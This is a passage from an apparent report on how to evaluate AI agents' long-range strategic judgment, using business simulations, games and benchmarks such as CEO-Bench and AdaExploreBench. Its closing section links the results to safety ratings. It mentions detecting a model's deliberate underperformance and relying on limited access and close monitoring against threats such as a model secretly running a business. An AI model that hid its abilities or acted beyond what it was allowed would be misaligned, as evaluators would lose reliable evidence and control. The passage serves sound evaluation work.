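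The ladder is reliable only if a model that beats one program at a level would also beat others of similar strength. Li, Lu and colleagues reduce the risk that this is false by using several differently built programs where they can. The gaps between levels can also be too large. In chess, all five leading models scored 0% at the level where they stopped, so the ladder hardly distinguished them. In Texas Hold'em, however, Gemini 3 Pro reached the top of the ladder.

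In 32 games, a model with a true win rate of 40% would reach the 50% mark by chance about one time in six. The ladder makes comparisons easier, but it doesn't separate strategic judgment from tactical skill, which these games also reward.

Replaying a saved position, as Duffy and colleagues did in Diplomacy, takes even fewer resources. But a test of strategic judgment would have to continue each replay until the consequences of the choice appeared, which would cancel much of the saving.

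### Include three simple baselines

Evaluators should also run the test with a player that does nothing, a greedy player and a well-tuned fixed rule in the agent's place. Published tests have used each of these or something close to it, but the need for all three is an inference, based on how differently each one affects the interpretation of a score. An agent that scores below the player that does nothing has made things worse by acting, as every business in the November contest did. An agent that beats the greedy player has done better than it would have by always taking the best immediate gain. If the fixed rule beats the agent, a steady policy is enough for a good score, and the test may not require a change of strategy.

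A tuned rule may fit only one simulated market, so its designer should tune it on different seeds from those in the test. Yan and colleagues checked their results with 26 extra runs of CEO Arena and found that the overall patterns didn't depend on the original rule.

Knowing the best possible result also helps. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate new two-player betting games and solved 27 of them exactly. Five leading models broke even against perfect play. The easier games can therefore show little further improvement, although harder ones still separated the models.

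### Change one feature at a time

A long simulated year can be difficult because it has many steps, because results arrive late, or because the market changes. A fair comparison varies only one of these factors. Chen and colleagues did this in CEO-Bench by shortening the run and, separately, weakening the competitor.

Evaluators can easily change two things at once by accident. Li and colleagues compared timed and untimed wargames in STAR, but they built a different agent architecture for each mode, so part of the difference they attributed to time pressure may come from the architecture.

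In one GENSTRAT experiment, models played against fixed programs, and the only thing that varied was whether they were given a description of the program's strategy. On five solved games, where 0 is the worst possible response to the program and 1 the best, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without the description and 1.02 with it. (Sampling error can push a score above 1.) Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 both times. GPT-5.4 seems to have lacked only knowledge of its opponent, while Llama couldn't use that knowledge when given it.

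An evaluator could do the same with the shop agent by telling it that nobody in town wants DVD players. If it kept ordering them, its failure to find this out for itself would not be its only problem.

Shadarevian and colleagues also measured how much the best action in each game depends on what happens later. In the third of games where it depends least, the gap between the best and worst of 12 models was 1.8 chips per game. In the third where it depends most, the gap was 5 chips. This seems to count against Barak and Edelman's expectation that an AI's lead shrinks as consequences reach further ahead. But the games average at most ten moves per player under random play, so "later" means a few moves later. The games also differ in other ways, such as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this dependence.

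Even a careful change can have side effects, as when CEO-Bench's shorter run left less time for investments to pay off.

### Leave the goal or the options partly open

If a test supplies the goal and a short list of actions, its designer has done much of the strategist's work. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) left more of that work to the 34 language models they tested, which ran a battery company for up to eight simulated years. An old technology brought in about 80% of the initial revenue, and a new one needed years of investment before it could grow. The instructions didn't specify whether to maximise profit, revenue or growth.

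Allen and McDonald gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year sales of the new technology. Several models from early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, scored above the average of 249 business students. The later models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below that average. GPT-5 earned good profits from the old batteries but put little into the new ones.

A player that has no stated goal and chooses profit hasn't clearly made a mistake, so the low score isn't clear evidence of poor long-range judgment. It partly reflects the researchers' scoring weights. To check this, they reran the simulation with instructions that emphasised the new technology. GPT-5 improved only slightly, so its choice of goal probably wasn't the whole explanation. The instructions made o3-mini do much worse, because it invested too heavily in the new batteries and was fired for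 poor results.

The main weakness of an open goal is that it is hard to score. Evaluators might address this by having each agent commit to a goal and explain it at the start. They could then score how well the agent achieved that goal, and ask people who don't know the outcome to rate the choice of goal. This proposal is an inference, not published practice.

### Change the rules midway

A model may already know how to win a published simulation. When Allen and McDonald asked six models about their simulation by name, four could describe it and explain how to win. They then renamed the company, products and markets, and no model could offer useful advice when asked about the simulation by its new name. That check used only the name, though, so a model that read the whole disguised case might still recognise it.

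A hidden change during the run protects better, because the agent has to notice that its plan no longer works. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the agent handles cases in fields such as finance and healthcare, choosing among four actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines the best action, and the agent can try out its own cases to learn the rule. Partway through, without announcement, a new factor replaces one that used to matter, and the effect of another factor reverses.

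Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol scored 62 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100. When Wang and colleagues ran the test without the change, the models scored 6.2 points higher on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 14.7 points, while GPT-6 Sol hardly gained, so most of its remaining errors had another cause.

Trying more cases didn't guarantee success. DeepSeek tried 113 on average, more than any other model, but came third. The four best models ranked in the same order on overall score and on identifying what had changed.

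This benchmark gives feedback after every batch of cases, so it tests whether an agent revises its beliefs, but not whether it can wait months for evidence. When a test changes the rules, an agent can also struggle because of new surface details rather than the new rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reports that new layouts or characters can slow agents' learning even when the rules stay the same. Evaluators should therefore include a version in which only the surface details change.

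*Learn2Play Bench* also describes the opposite problem, in which an agent draws too broad a lesson from one failure. In a gem-making game, an agent tried a single combination, which failed, and its later instructions were not to try any other untested combination. The shop agent would make a similar mistake if it gave up on all electronics because DVD players hadn't sold.

### Record reasons and forecasts before the results

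A bad decision can lead to a good outcome, so evaluators need a record of what the agent expected when it made the decision. In the battery simulation, each model submitted 14 numbers a year, including its sales forecasts, and a written explanation of its strategy. Evaluators could use such records to score judgment separately from profit, although Allen and McDonald scored only the results.

In that simulation, a player may spend at most 3% of its forecast revenue on research, so a player who wants a larger research budget has a reason to forecast high. A player can also lose its job for missing a forecast badly, which limits the exaggeration but encourages cautious forecasts. Forecasts intended as evidence of judgment shouldn't affect the player's budget or survival.

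Asking an agent what it believes can also change its beliefs. Someone who has to explain in July which products are selling may notice a problem they would otherwise have missed. Wang and colleagues asked agents what they believed about the rule just before it changed and again at the end, but removed these exchanges from what the agents later saw.

An agent's written reasons may not be its real ones, so evaluators should compare them with its actions. Shadarevian and colleagues used a language model to rate almost 10,000 written explanations of moves. Explanations that showed planning further ahead were associated with larger winnings in the games where later events mattered most. This makes the explanations more credible as evidence, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the winnings.

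### Test several harnesses

In CivBench V, the same change of harness raised some models' ratings and lowered another's. An evaluator who uses only one harness may therefore be measuring how well that harness suits the model.

The drawback is that testing two planners and two executors in three harnesses takes about 4,000 games, because there are 12 combinations and the invented example needs about 330 games for each. Picking the best of several harnesses also favours lucky results, so the evaluator should run the winning combination again on new seeds. Adding and removing reminders to review plans, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of the judgment comes from the harness.

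### Compare with skilled people

Without a human comparison, evaluators can't tell whether an agent is weak or the task is too hard for anyone to do well. Allen and McDonald's 249 students each spent one or two hours on the battery simulation outside class, and only their first attempts counted. Their course covered the kind of technological change that the simulation contains. From 2023 on, some may have used AI despite instructions not to, though results in those years weren't noticeably better.

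The average student is also a low standard. The students made a mean profit of \$62 million, and the reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about \$80 million, so many probably did very badly. Comparing models with the best tenth of students, or with experienced managers, would be more informative. People should have the same information and deadline as the agent, and some should have AI tools if the evaluation is meant to show whether AI could outcompete human organisations. But skilled people are expensive to hire, and few would work through 500 simulated days for a test.

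### How current tests compare

The scores below are judgments about the published designs. "Partly" means that a test meets part of the criterion, for example by using only one of the three baselines.

| Test | Planner and executor | Baselines | One change at a time | Open goal or options | Rule change | Reasons and forecasts | Several harnesses | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
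| CivBench V | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| CivBench VI | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Risk (Ekne) | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Web tasks (Zambrano and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| STAR | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| CEO-Bench | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
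| CEO Arena | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| BotzoneBench | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| GENSTRAT | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| AdaExploreBench | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Battery simulation (Allen and McDonald) | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

CEO-Bench fully meets three criteria, the most of any test, but it can't separate planning from execution. The only test that fully varies planners and executors uses short web tasks that require little strategic judgment. Adding a second executor to CivBench V would probably be the easiest way to improve on both, because its planner and executor are already separate.

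### Can a designer create deep uncertainty?

A test can involve deep uncertainty even though somebody wrote its rules and knows the right model, because deep uncertainty depends on what the agent knows. The agent may lack even a complete list of possible models.

Many tests give the agent too much information. The betting games in GENSTRAT are new, but every player gets the rulebook, so the uncertainty is mostly about cards and opponents. AdaExploreBench hides the rule but describes the four families it can come from. A designer could leave one family out of the description, or ask a separate team to invent a change that the agent's developers haven't seen. A test could also include disagreement about values. For example, two simulated owners could want different things from the same shop, and the agent would have to find a plan that both would accept.

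The objection is still partly right, because somebody thought of every simulated surprise, and an agent trained on enough of them can learn what evaluators tend to change. A high score is therefore only limited evidence that an agent can handle unprecedented situations. A low score is more informative if the agent was trying, because an agent that can't adapt to a change the test's designer fully understood will probably do no better with one that nobody understands.

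Real markets aren't limited to what a simulation's designer built in, but evaluators can't rerun them with one feature changed. A sensible programme would use simulations to find out why an agent succeeds or fails, and real trials to check whether the explanation holds outside the simulation.

### A rule for using the results

A developer or regulator should become more concerned when the complete system does something dangerous, whichever ability was responsible. They should also be more concerned about high tactical skill if a person could supply the strategy. They should worry more about a model acting independently for long periods if its plans beat those of skilled people across several executors and it notices hidden changes and revises its plans, even if its own execution is still clumsy.

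A poor strategic score shouldn't lower a rating based on dangerous tactical skill. Strategic weakness should reassure evaluators only if the threat needs strategic judgment, nobody else could plausibly supply that judgment, and the evaluators tried hard to bring out the model's best performance and to detect deliberate failure.

Evaluators should also consider the upper end of the uncertainty range, not just the average. Suppose the threshold is winning half of all games against skilled people, and a model wins 13 of 32. Its win rate is 41%, but the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 58%, so the result doesn't show that the model is below the threshold.

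Developers will often have no good evidence about a model's strategic judgment. They should then assume that the model has as much of it as the threat requires, rather than claim that it lacks the ability. They should also show that safeguards such as limited access and close monitoring would be enough under that assumption.

This could lead to unnecessary safeguards on harmless models, so the assumption should apply only to threats for which the model already has the tactical skill and access it would need. For example, a model with no access to money or outside computers wouldn't need safeguards against running a secret business for a year. The developer should run the missing tests before giving it that access.
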